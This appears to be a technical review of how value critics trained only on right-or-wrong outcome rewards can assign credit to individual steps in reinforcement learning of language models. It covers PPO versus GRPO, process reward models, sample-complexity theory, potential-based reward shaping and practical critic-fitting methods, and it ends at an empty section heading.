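# Value critics trained only on outcome rewards as a replacement for step-by-step annotation in language model training

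## Outcome rewards, step labels and value critics

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes a solution, a checker scores it, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In mathematics, programming and many tasks that involve tools, the checker scores only the final result, as right or wrong. A value critic is another model, trained on those scores, that estimates how likely the first model is to succeed from any point in an attempt. Critics interest researchers because they could show which steps helped without the expense of having people or a stronger model label every step.

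*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows why single steps matter. A model has to find the x-coordinate at which two curves have parallel tangents. It starts well, but in its fourth step it dismisses a valid solution. If the attempt then ends in a wrong answer, it scores 0. A trainer that has only this score penalizes the sound early steps as much as the mistake, which makes the model less likely to start the problem that way again.

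Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment, and it grows with the length of the attempt. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts an easy mathematics answer at about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and a hard competition answer at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Models that work as agents, using tools over dozens of turns, routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can then lower the credit given to dozens of correct actions after it.

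### Students, rollouts and rewards

The student is the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete attempt by the student at a task. The student samples each token from its own probabilities, so two rollouts on the same task usually differ, and one may succeed while the other fails. A state, or prefix, is the task plus everything the student has written or observed up to a given point, including any web search results or code output. The outcome reward is a single score given at the end of the rollout, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

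Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this training, collect a batch of rollouts and assign a number to every action in them. They then adjust the student so that actions with positive numbers become more probable and actions with negative numbers less so. If the number were the raw reward, every action in a failed rollout would get 0, and the student would learn nothing from it. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the score the student was expected to get, so that actions in failed rollouts get negative numbers.

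A natural baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which is the expected outcome reward if this student continues from state s. With rewards of 0 and 1, V(s) is the student's chance of success from s. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the student's average from the same state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after the student takes action a in state s. When an action only adds text, it fully determines the next state, so the advantage equals the value after the step minus the value before it.

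A trainer could estimate V(s) by restarting the student from s many times and counting the successes, but that is slow, and a single rollout is not enough. A critic is a trained model that estimates V(s) directly.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a critic alongside the student. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) describe the standard version in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. The critic outputs a number for each prefix of a rollout and is trained to minimize the squared difference between that number and a target. In the simplest case, the target is the reward the rollout eventually received. PPO uses the critic's numbers to compute an advantage for each token. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio of its old probability in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

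Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The student makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the attempt gets the same credit.

If the student solves the tangent problem in three of ten attempts, GRPO gives every token of a successful attempt a credit of about +1.53 and every token of a failed one about −0.65. So the good opening and the mistake in step four both get about −0.65.

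A critic can separate the correct opening from the mistake. The one that Shan and colleagues trained put the value at 0.6 after the opening and at 0.1 after the mistake. The expected reward at the outset was 0.3, and the final reward was 0. If each step is credited with the change in value, the opening gets 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, the mistake gets 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and whatever follows gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. These add up to −0.3, the difference between the final reward and the expected reward. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, show that, in general, the critic changes how the total is divided among the steps but not the total itself. PPO often blends these changes in value with the final outcome, but the quality of the credit still depends on the critic's estimates.

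The group method also uses more attempts per task. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, it makes 16 attempts at each task, while the critic-based methods make one. When all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, each reward equals the average, so all the credits are zero and the student learns nothing from the group. *T1* (2026), on training an agent for long command-line tasks, gives this as one reason for choosing PPO.

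### Three sources of credit for single steps

People can read each step of a solution and mark it right or wrong. Hunter Lightman and colleagues published the best-known collection of such labels, PRM800K, in 2023. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that it required annotators with detailed instructions and elaborate procedures, and they call the cost prohibitive. Labelling also requires a way to divide solutions into steps and people who can follow them, which is a demanding requirement for competition mathematics. People cannot read every rollout in a training run, so trainers fit a process reward model, which scores single steps, to the labels they have and use it to score the rest.

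Another model can label the steps instead of human annotators. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had a 72-billion-parameter model check the steps in a set of 860,000 examples. StepTool, a method that Kumar and colleagues describe, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score each step during training. This is cheaper than human labour, though the trainer still has to pay for a large model to process a lot of text. It also requires a model that can tell good steps from bad in the relevant domain, and a laboratory training its strongest model may not have a better model to use as a judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that model judges also have biases, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

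Training a critic on outcomes requires rollouts from the student and a reliable way to check final results, such as reference answers or program tests, but no step labels. The student must also succeed some of the time, because if every rollout fails, every target is 0 and the critic has no differences to learn from.

Training a value critic takes extra computation and memory. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues took their student and critic from a training run that used roughly 560,000 checked rollouts, although the same rollouts also improved the student. Hou, Li and colleagues note in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a separate critic as large as the student roughly doubles the memory needed for training. For a student of 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts one copy of the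 model at 140 gigabytes. Kumar and colleagues avoid the second copy by attaching a small value-predicting layer to the student's own network. By contrast, Shan and colleagues use a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, and each training iteration needs about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO.

### Correctness and value

Step labels and a critic's estimates differ in what they measure as well as in cost. A correctness label records whether a step is right, while a critic estimates the chance that the model being trained will succeed from that point. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which a process reward model evaluates the current step and a value model predicts where the solution may end up.

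In this example, a student has to decide whether 91 is prime and answers correctly 80% of the time. The values below are invented, and each row shows a different way the student might continue from the same point.

| What the student writes | Is the step right? | Value before | Value after | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We need to decide whether 91 is prime." | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
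| "The digits add up to 11, so 3 does not divide 91." | No, they add up to 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "7 × 13 = 91." | Yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | +0.19 |
| "Nothing from 2 to 9 divides 91, so it is prime." | No, 7 does | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

A grader of correctness would reward restating the question, which is correct but does not help the student, and penalise the mistake with the digits. That mistake does no harm, because 3 does not divide 91 anyway and the student can go on to try 7. An accurate critic would therefore give both steps about zero. In the last two rows the label and the change in value agree, so people can easily mistake one for the other.

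In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use restating the question as an example of a step that makes no progress. They argue that step rewards should measure progress, meaning the change in the likelihood of a correct final answer, because a student may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues point out that using a search tool unnecessarily on an easy question leaves the chance of success roughly unchanged. Such a search earns no credit, even if it is well worded and returns accurate results.

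A step's value, unlike its correctness, also depends on which model continues from it. Setlur and colleagues describe a case where a weak model struggles to solve the problem from either a correct step or an incorrect one, while a strong model solves it from both. Neither model's success rate separates the two steps, so Setlur and colleagues propose measuring progress with a suitably chosen model other than the student. A correct step can even lower a student's value, for instance when it opens a valid line of calculation that the student usually gets wrong.

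The two measures are easy to confuse because one common way of producing step labels actually estimates value. In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues had a model complete each partial solution eight times and marked the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. The slip over the digits of 91 would almost certainly be marked correct under that rule. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 further completions. The models they trained on these labels were worse at locating errors than a model trained on human labels.

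Whether to measure value or the correctness of each step depends on the purpose. If the goal is a model that gets more answers right, value closely matches that goal, and an error that doesn't affect the final answer matters little. If people will read the reasoning and rely on it, such errors matter, but training a critic only on outcomes doesn't teach it to penalize them. Zhang and colleagues note that capable models still regularly reach correct answers through flawed calculations or derivations, so these errors are not rare.

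### How critics went out of use and returned

Early training from human feedback routinely used critics. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, went through supervised tuning, then the training of a reward model on human preferences, then PPO, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and open-source developers largely abandoned critics, according to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Li and colleagues trace the change to the arguments that a critic took a lot of memory and compute to store and train, and that its estimates were too unreliable to justify this. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) supports the complaint about reliability, reporting that PPO critics tell one attempt from another but miss changes in value within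 a single attempt.

Among the 2025 attempts to fix value critics, Qi and colleagues single out VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the language model's own training begins, and VAPO, which also adapts the credit calculation to the length of the response. More attempts followed in 2026, as developers moved from single answers to long tasks with tools, where running several attempts at each task takes a lot of computation. The Chinese company Z.ai used the critic-based method of Hou and colleagues, which takes one rollout per task, to train GLM-5.2, an open model of about 750 billion parameters. It had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai switched because attempts ran so long that the team divided them into pieces, which it could not easily average across a group. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports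 that Z.ai kept the method for the next version and applied it to a larger and more varied set of tasks.

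## What outcome labels can reveal about single steps

A critic gets one label per attempt, 1 for success or 0 for failure, but it has to estimate the chance of success at every prefix. A single label reveals little about any particular step. But over many attempts, some steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and a critic can learn that pattern without anyone labeling the steps.

### Why the final result can label every prefix

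The trainer makes training data by cutting each rollout at various points and labeling every prefix with the rollout's final reward. Kumar and colleagues train their critic this way, cutting wherever the student starts or finishes using a tool. Many of the labels look wrong, because a prefix with no mistakes gets a 0 if the student slips later, and a prefix with a serious mistake gets a 1 if the student recovers.

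These labels still lead the critic to the right number, because of how squared error works. Suppose the critic outputs the number c for prefix s, and R is the final reward. The expected squared error is

E[(R − c)² | s] = Var(R | s) + (E[R | s] − c)².

The first term comes from luck in how attempts from s turn out, and c does not affect it. The second term is zero only when c = E[R | s], the average final reward of attempts that pass through s. If the attempts are the student's own, that average is V(s). Rollouts from a stronger model would instead teach the critic that model's chances of success. If the true chance is 0.7, a critic that outputs 0.7 is off by 0.3 when an attempt succeeds and by 0.7 when it fails, but any other output would have a higher average loss.

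### A worked example

Suppose a student attempts one problem 100 times. It takes approach A in 50 attempts, of which 35 succeed, and approach B in the other 50, of which 5 succeed. The estimates are V(start) = 40/100 = 0.40, V(A) = 35/50 = 0.70 and V(B) = 5/50 = 0.10. Choosing A raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.70, so that step receives a credit of +0.30. Choosing B lowers it to 0.10, so that step receives −0.30. The rest of the attempt receives the final reward minus the value of the chosen approach.

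| Attempt | Number | Credit for the choice | Credit for the rest | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, succeeds | 35 | +0.30 | 1 − 0.70 = +0.30 | +0.60 |
| A, fails | 15 | +0.30 | 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 | −0.40 |
| B, succeeds | 5 | −0.30 | 1 − 0.10 = +0.90 | +0.60 |
| B, fails | 45 | −0.30 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | −0.40 |

In a failed attempt through A, the choice of A still gets a credit of +0.30, and the work after it gets −0.70. As in the tangent problem, the credits add up to R − V(start), which here is −0.40. This works for any number of steps because the credits form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate value is added when the student reaches that state and subtracted when the student moves on.

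It matters that all 100 attempts are at the same problem. If the trainer pooled attempts at different problems and ignored which was which, approach A might look good only because the student uses it more often on easy ones. A critic can avoid this error because each prefix includes the problem.

The estimates also contain sampling error. For a success rate p measured over n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.049 for V(start), 0.065 for V(A) and 0.042 for V(B). The credit of +0.30 for choosing A has a standard error of about 0.04 if the attempts stay evenly split between the two approaches. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many attempts, so with 400 attempts in the same proportions the error on V(A) would be 0.032.

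A and B are easy to tell apart because their success rates differ by 0.60. Most steps change the success rate far less. If two ways of writing a step led to success rates of 0.51 and 0.49, the trainer would need about 5,000 attempts with each before the gap was twice its standard error.

Real training rarely provides even 50 attempts per prefix. After a few hundred tokens, a prefix has usually occurred only once, and a single result has a standard error of 0.46 when the true chance of success is 0.70. The critic therefore has to pool evidence from similar prefixes, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well it identifies prefixes with similar chances of success. Cutting a rollout into more prefixes adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all share one label.

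*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only outcomes can tell whether a step was correct only if the step's correctness affects the outcomes that follow. The student that added up the digits of 91 wrongly still had an 80% chance of answering correctly, so no number of outcome labels would expose that mistake.

### The case that step rewards are unnecessary

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that under standard assumptions a learner needs only modestly more attempts to learn from outcomes than from a reward for each step. They compare two fixed datasets of attempts, each attempt H steps long. One dataset records a reward for every step, and the other records only the sum of those rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner has to find a good policy without collecting new attempts, a setting known as offline reinforcement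 learning.

Their method reconstructs the missing step rewards from data that records only their totals. It uses half of the data to choose, from a set of candidate step-reward functions, the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in step rewards for the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that requires step rewards.

The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what other policies would do. For each state and action, take the probability that a new policy reaches it and divide by the probability that the data-collecting policy did. The largest such ratio is C, the state-action concentrability coefficient. In the main version of the theorem, C has to cover every policy the learner might end up choosing. With n attempts, the error in judging a policy's expected reward is then at most, up to a constant,

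H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. To bring the error down to ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³C/ε². Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by eight. That is the sense in which outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon": the extra data grow as a fixed power of H, whereas an exponential cost could double with every added step. A polynomial factor can still be large, since 20³ is 8,000.

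The theorem depends on C, a ratio for single steps, whereas earlier analyses often relied on a similar ratio for whole attempts, which can be much larger. In a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, assume that the state records only the step number and the data contain random choices. A policy that always makes one particular choice at each step is twice as likely as the data to make that choice, so C = 2, but it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to produce the complete sequence.

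The hard part of the proof is handling errors that cancel. A reconstructed reward could be 0.5 too high at step 3 and 0.5 too low at step 4 and still give the correct total. Jia and colleagues use the fact that many attempts pass through the same state, and that what follows a state does not depend on the steps that led to it. The data therefore combine many beginnings with many endings. If the error varied from one beginning to another, it would show up in the totals. An error that is the same for every beginning can also cancel under new policies, in which case it does no harm.

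This argument is much weaker for language models. When the state is the whole prefix, only one sequence of steps leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, while discussing a method that trains language models on preferences, that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. In the 20-step task, the coverage ratio rises from 2 back to a million. The problem is easier for a trainer who collects fresh rollouts, because the critic only has to evaluate the student that produced them, so the ratio is 1. Coverage becomes a concern when the trainer reuses old rollouts or wants to predict how a very different student would perform.

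The theorem's step rewards also differ from an annotator's correctness labels because they are portions of the total reward. If only the final check gives a reward, every earlier step reward is 0, and the two datasets contain the same information. Correctness labels would add information that neither dataset has, so the theorem does not show that the labels are useless.

### Advantages as step rewards

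In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also prove a result more directly relevant to critics, that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as a process reward model. When any other policy π chooses the actions, their advantages under μ add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected reward. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest average total advantage also has the highest expected reward. When the advantages are only estimates, the possible loss in expected reward grows with their error, the number of steps and the coverage ratio.

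Raw success probabilities do not have this property. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the policy that maximises the sum of Q-values (the chances of success after each action) falls short of the best policy by at least a third. The A/B problem shows how this can happen. Suppose A relies on a tool that works 70% of the time, whatever the student writes next. B works whenever the student makes a certain substitution, which it does in 10% of attempts. The best plan is B followed by the substitution, because that combination always succeeds.

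The Q-values sum to 1.40 for A (0.70 + 0.70) and 1.10 for the better plan (0.10 + 1.00), so a learner that maximises this sum would choose A. The advantages sum to 0.30 for A (0.30 + 0) and 0.60 for the better plan (−0.30 + 0.90), so a learner that maximises their sum instead would choose the better plan.

The theorem assumes an optimiser that finds a nearly optimal policy for the rewards it receives, which ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee. In the example, choosing B earns −0.30 because the current student usually fails to take advantage of it. Training on that credit makes B rarer, so the student may settle on A before it has learned the substitution.

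### When outcome labels cost much more

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how much more data a learner needs when it sees only total rewards. Each of the H steps has a reward between 0 and 1, so totals range up to H. With good coverage, learning from totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, ignoring logarithms, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² when the learner sees every step reward. In their hardest case, a chain with one state per step and two actions, only the rewards are uncertain, so the extra factor of H comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

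Learning from outcomes alone can take far more attempts when the outcome is not a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks where an attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Such a task can resemble a combination lock with H two-way switches. A learner that sees which switches are right can open the lock after one attempt, but one that sees only whether the lock opened learns almost nothing from a failure, and a random setting works with probability 1/2^H. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C is at most 2. Under their bound, a learner facing a 20-step task needs about 262,000 attempts before its expected shortfall can drop to one eighth.

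This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which requires the outcome to be a sum of step rewards. A trainer could turn the lock into such a task by recording every earlier choice in the state and giving the whole reward at the last step. The coverage ratio would then rise to 2^H, and training would again need exponentially many samples.

One bad step may ruin a mathematical solution, but training is usually still feasible because the student does better than guess at each step. A student that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts, which gives a critic plenty of successes to learn from. At 50% per step, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

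*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own attempts. If some single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies do, the paper's algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to H³/ε², about a factor of H more than a comparable algorithm with step rewards. The paper also describes tasks only two steps long whose reward depends on d numerical features. In these tasks, a learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one with only outcomes needs a number that grows exponentially in d. The learner with step rewards succeeds by exploiting the structure of the reward function, an advantage it loses if it sees only totals.

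In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) considers a model that learns to judge whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Theorem 2.33 states that the model needs about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The theorem applies when two models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently.

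The published proof does not establish this. In the main text, the error bound with T examples is proportional to n·ln(T/n)/T for step labels and n·ln(T)/T for outcome labels. These differ only inside the logarithm, so their ratio approaches 1 as T grows. In the appendix, the number of examples needed for a small target error δ is proportional to n·log(1/δ)/δ with step labels and n/δ with outcome labels, which would mean that outcome labels require fewer examples. The appendix then concludes with a ratio of T/log T, substituting the number of examples for the number of steps.

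Guo also reports an experiment on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in which outcome supervision needed about 4.8 times as many examples as step supervision to bring the checker's error down to 15%. Chains there averaged 14.3 steps, so an example with every step labelled carries about 14 labels, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels in total. An average over one benchmark cannot confirm how the ratio of examples grows with n.

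As Guo notes, even a valid proof would not conflict with Jia and colleagues' result, because n/ln n is well within a polynomial factor. The tasks also differ, since Guo's learner evaluates finished chains and Jia and colleagues' learner searches for a policy that earns more reward.

### Potential-based reward shaping

The credits in the A/B table are a type of reward that researchers studied long before language models. Trainers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, to help a learner that seldom reaches the final reward. Poorly chosen extra rewards can change which behavior earns the most. For example, a robot that earns a point whenever it moves closer to a goal may collect more points by moving in circles than by reaching the goal.

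Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a safe form. The trainer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds to the reward for each move

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extras in any attempt add up to −Φ(start). Every policy pays the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form is safe without further assumptions about the task.

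If the potential is V, an intermediate step earns V(next) − V(current) and the last step earns R − V(current), as in the table. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero at the end. If the trainer instead added the critic's estimate for the finished answer to the reward, a wrong answer rated 0.9 would earn 0.9 more than a wrong answer rated 0.

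The choice of potential still affects how fast the learner improves. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. A good potential therefore speeds up learning by providing better initial estimates, while a poor one introduces errors that the learner has to correct.

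These guarantees assume a fixed potential, but a critic changes during training. Suppose the critic rates A at 0.70 when the student chooses it, and an update lowers that rating to 0.55 before the trainer scores the rest of the attempt. The two credits are then 0.70 − 0.40 and R − 0.55, which add up to R − 0.40 + 0.15. Every attempt through A gets the extra 0.15 regardless of its result. The trainer can prevent this by scoring the whole attempt with one saved version of the critic.

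Saving a version of the critic does not keep the potential constant over the whole run. Even a perfect critic's estimates must change as the student improves, because the quantity being estimated changes. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses a learner's current value estimates as the potential and notes that this raises questions about convergence. The paper proves that its method converges, but that method estimates the fixed value of the best possible policy, while a critic in language model training estimates the value of the current student.

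A wrong critic can do harm even if it never changes. The shaping theorem applies when the trainer credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. If the trainer credits each step only with its own change in value, later changes don't affect the credit for an earlier choice. Suppose the critic's value before the choice is 0.40, and it rates A at 0.05 when the true value is 0.70, but rates B correctly at 0.10. Choosing A then earns 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, while choosing B earns −0.30. The work after A earns 0.70 − 0.05 = +0.65 on average, so the total for A is +0.30, but the student still learns to choose B, the worse approach, more often. Adding the later credit to the choice of A would correct the error but bring back the noise of the final result. The setting λ controls how much later credit the trainer adds.

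## Collecting rollouts and fitting the critic

To build a critic, a trainer samples rollouts from the student, checks their final answers, picks the states to score, and labels each state with the outcome of its rollout. The trainer then fits the critic to these labels, tests it on held-out tasks, and keeps training it as the student changes.

### Sampling and checking rollouts

The rollouts should come from the current student, using the same tools, instructions and sampling settings as in training. Kumar and colleagues, for example, sample each token with exactly the probability the student assigns to it. A student that always wrote its most likely token would succeed at a somewhat different rate, so the critic's estimates would be slightly inaccurate for it.

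With a fixed budget, the trainer can make one attempt at each of many tasks or several attempts at fewer tasks. Qi and colleagues make one attempt per task, while Kumar and colleagues make five at each of 256 questions in every training step. Repeated attempts give the critic different results from the same starting point, but they leave room for fewer new tasks.

The checker's scale determines how to read the critic's values. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so a 70% chance of success corresponds to a value of 0.4 rather than 0.7. If the checker gives partial credit, the critic estimates an expected score instead of a chance of success. Kumar and colleagues tried this by replacing exact matching with a measure of word overlap. The average over five benchmarks hardly changed (48.2 against 48.0), because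 gains on factual questions offset losses on calculations, where an answer with one wrong digit can still overlap heavily with the right one.

### Choosing the states to score

The trainer can score every token or only a few points in each rollout. Kumar and colleagues score the points where the student starts or finishes using a tool, which gives about three states per rollout. To test whether location matters, they placed the same number of scoring points at line breaks or random tokens instead and fitted a new critic for each version. With a 3-billion-parameter student, the five-benchmark average fell from 48.0 to 43.6 with line breaks and to 42.2 with random tokens. Both versions also lost the scoring point between a tool's raw output and the student's summary of it. Removing only that point lowered the average to 46.0, so its absence may explain part of the drop.

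Hou and colleagues got better results from scoring every token the student wrote. After 400 training steps, their student answered 89.8% of the problems on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 87.3% when the critic scored only the last token of each turn. The two findings are compatible because Hou and colleagues allowed attempts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a single turn could contain long reasoning with good and bad parts. Kumar and colleagues capped each segment at 2,048 tokens, and most of their segments end with a visible change, such as a search result arriving.

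### Choosing the target

When the final reward R serves as the target for every scored state, researchers call it a Monte Carlo target. A bootstrapped target replaces part of R with the critic's own estimates for later states. If n more states follow s before the end, the target is

(1 − λ)[V(s₁) + λV(s₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₙ)] + λⁿR,

where s₁ to sₙ are those later states. At λ = 1 only R remains. At λ = 0 the target is simply the critic's estimate for the next state.

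Bootstrapping reduces noise because a later estimate already averages over some of the luck in how an attempt turns out. But if the later estimates are wrong, the critic learns from its own errors. In a long response, R also has almost no weight in the targets for early tokens. With λ = 0.95, its weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end, and with λ = 0.99, it is about 0.004% at 1,000 tokens before the end.

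Collecting more rollouts averages out the noise in Monte Carlo targets but does not remove the bias in bootstrapped ones. Kumar and colleagues add that a reward of 0 or 1 limits how large the noise can be. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) also uses Monte Carlo targets throughout.

Qi and colleagues tested the choice while developing their method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should bring the model's success rate on these problems to nearly 100%, so a failure suggests a fault in the method rather than in the model or the problems. They changed one component at a time, starting with PPO's clipping rule, under which training collapsed. They then set the λ used for the student's credit to 0.99, which makes the credit depend more on the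 critic and so exposes its errors.

Training was unstable when the critic's targets were bootstrapped at the same λ. Monte Carlo targets made it more stable and faster. The bootstrapped critic still scored close to 1 on explained variance, a common measure of how much of the variation in the target the predictions account for, because its targets consisted largely of its own earlier estimates. Computing explained variance against actual outcomes avoids this problem.

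### Keeping estimates within the range of the reward

Most critics produce their estimate with a linear layer, which can output any number, but an expected reward must lie between the lowest and highest possible rewards. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the critic assigns a state a value of 1.4, then R − V is −0.4 when the attempt succeeds, and the student gets negative credit for a success.

Qi and colleagues prevent this by passing the layer's output z through a scaled arctangent:

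V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π).

In the 1,460-problem study, the student's success rate approached 100% with the bounded critic. The unbounded critic made predictions outside the range from 0 to 1, and training became unstable. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

Kumar and colleagues use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to keep the critic's output between 0 and 1. They turn off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, for the layers that produce the estimate, because the penalty would pull predictions toward 0.5.

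### Fitting the critic before the student trains

Trainers used to start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a model that grades finished responses. Yuan and colleagues found that this can ruin training on long reasoning. The reward model gave low scores to the early parts of a response because they were incomplete, so its estimates tended to rise as the response went on, however good or bad the reasoning was. Those rises added up to positive credit for early tokens. The student's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

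VC-PPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, pretrains the critic. The trainer freezes the language model, keeps sampling responses from it, and fits the critic to Monte Carlo targets until the error and the explained variance settle. Reinforcement learning then starts from the saved critic. Yuan and colleagues saw the error drop quickly at first, which they attribute to the critic's outputs moving into the right range. The error then fell more slowly, and they think the critic learned which tokens help during this phase.

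Stopping critic pretraining in the first phase hurt the student's performance. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, students whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on AIME problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic with 150 steps may have overfitted. The evidence for that is weak, since the 100-step and 150-step students scored almost the same on a science benchmark (48.5% and 48.4%) and the 150-step student scored slightly higher on a programming benchmark.

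VC-PPO also sets λ separately for the critic's target and the student's credit. The critic uses 1.0, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength. The student uses a lower value because noise harms its updates more than it harms the critic's training. With the critic at 1.0, the student scored 34.3% on AIME at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.0. Ordinary PPO, with λ = 0.95 for both and no pretraining, scored 5.6%. These comparisons are strong evidence for setting the student's λ just below 1. Qi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for setting the critic's λ to 1, because they changed only that setting.

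### CARL's warm-up

CARL, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed at Microsoft AI, trains language models to use search and calculation tools only when they need them. The team used it to train the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. Before training each model, they warmed up its critic on 32,000 rollouts.

The student first attempted each of about 16,000 questions five times without tools. Kumar and colleagues classed a question as within the student's knowledge if at least one attempt was correct, and beyond it otherwise. The student also attempted each question when instructed to use a tool. This produced four groups of data, shown here for the 7B student.

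| Question | Instruction | Rollouts | What the critic can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the student's knowledge | No tools | 7,200 | The student will probably succeed without help |
| Within the student's knowledge | Must use a tool | 7,200 | Unnecessary tool use can introduce errors |
| Beyond the student's knowledge | No tools | 8,800 | The student will probably fail without help |
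| Beyond the student's knowledge | Must use a tool | 8,800 | How tool results, and the student's summaries of them, change its chances |

The sorting determines the mix of rollouts but doesn't change their labels. The team collected about 30% of the data with a better search engine than the one used in later training, so that the critic would learn from both helpful and unhelpful results. They also drew questions evenly from clusters of similar ones, to keep the critic from basing its predictions on a question's topic.

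Fitting the critic took 1,800 to 2,400 updates, each on 256 states. Because CARL's critic shares the student's network, these updates also change the student. Kumar and colleagues limited the change by giving the shared network a learning rate one tenth of the one used for the critic's own layers.

### Testing on held-out tasks

The trainer should hold out whole tasks, not just individual prefixes. All the prefixes of a rollout share one label, so a critic that had seen some of them could score well on the others by recognizing the rollout. Kumar and colleagues did not start training the student until the critic had passed three tests on held-out data:

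- It had to rank a question within the student's knowledge above one beyond it at least 70% of the time.
- After a search, its estimate had to move in the right direction in at least 60% of cases.
- Its explained variance, measured against actual outcomes, had to reach 0.45.

All six critics in the main experiments, three at each model size, passed the tests within 2,400 updates. The tests are minimum standards, and a critic warmed up on unsorted data passed the first one by ranking questions correctly 72% of the time.

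A trainer may also need to fit the critic more than once. Shan and colleagues trained conventional critics of several sizes to predict a frozen student's success rate, repeating each setup ten times. They then compared the predictions with the average outcome of several real continuations from held-out states. At every size, the error varied sharply with the random seed, so a single training run can produce an unusually poor critic.

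### What the warm-up cost and gained

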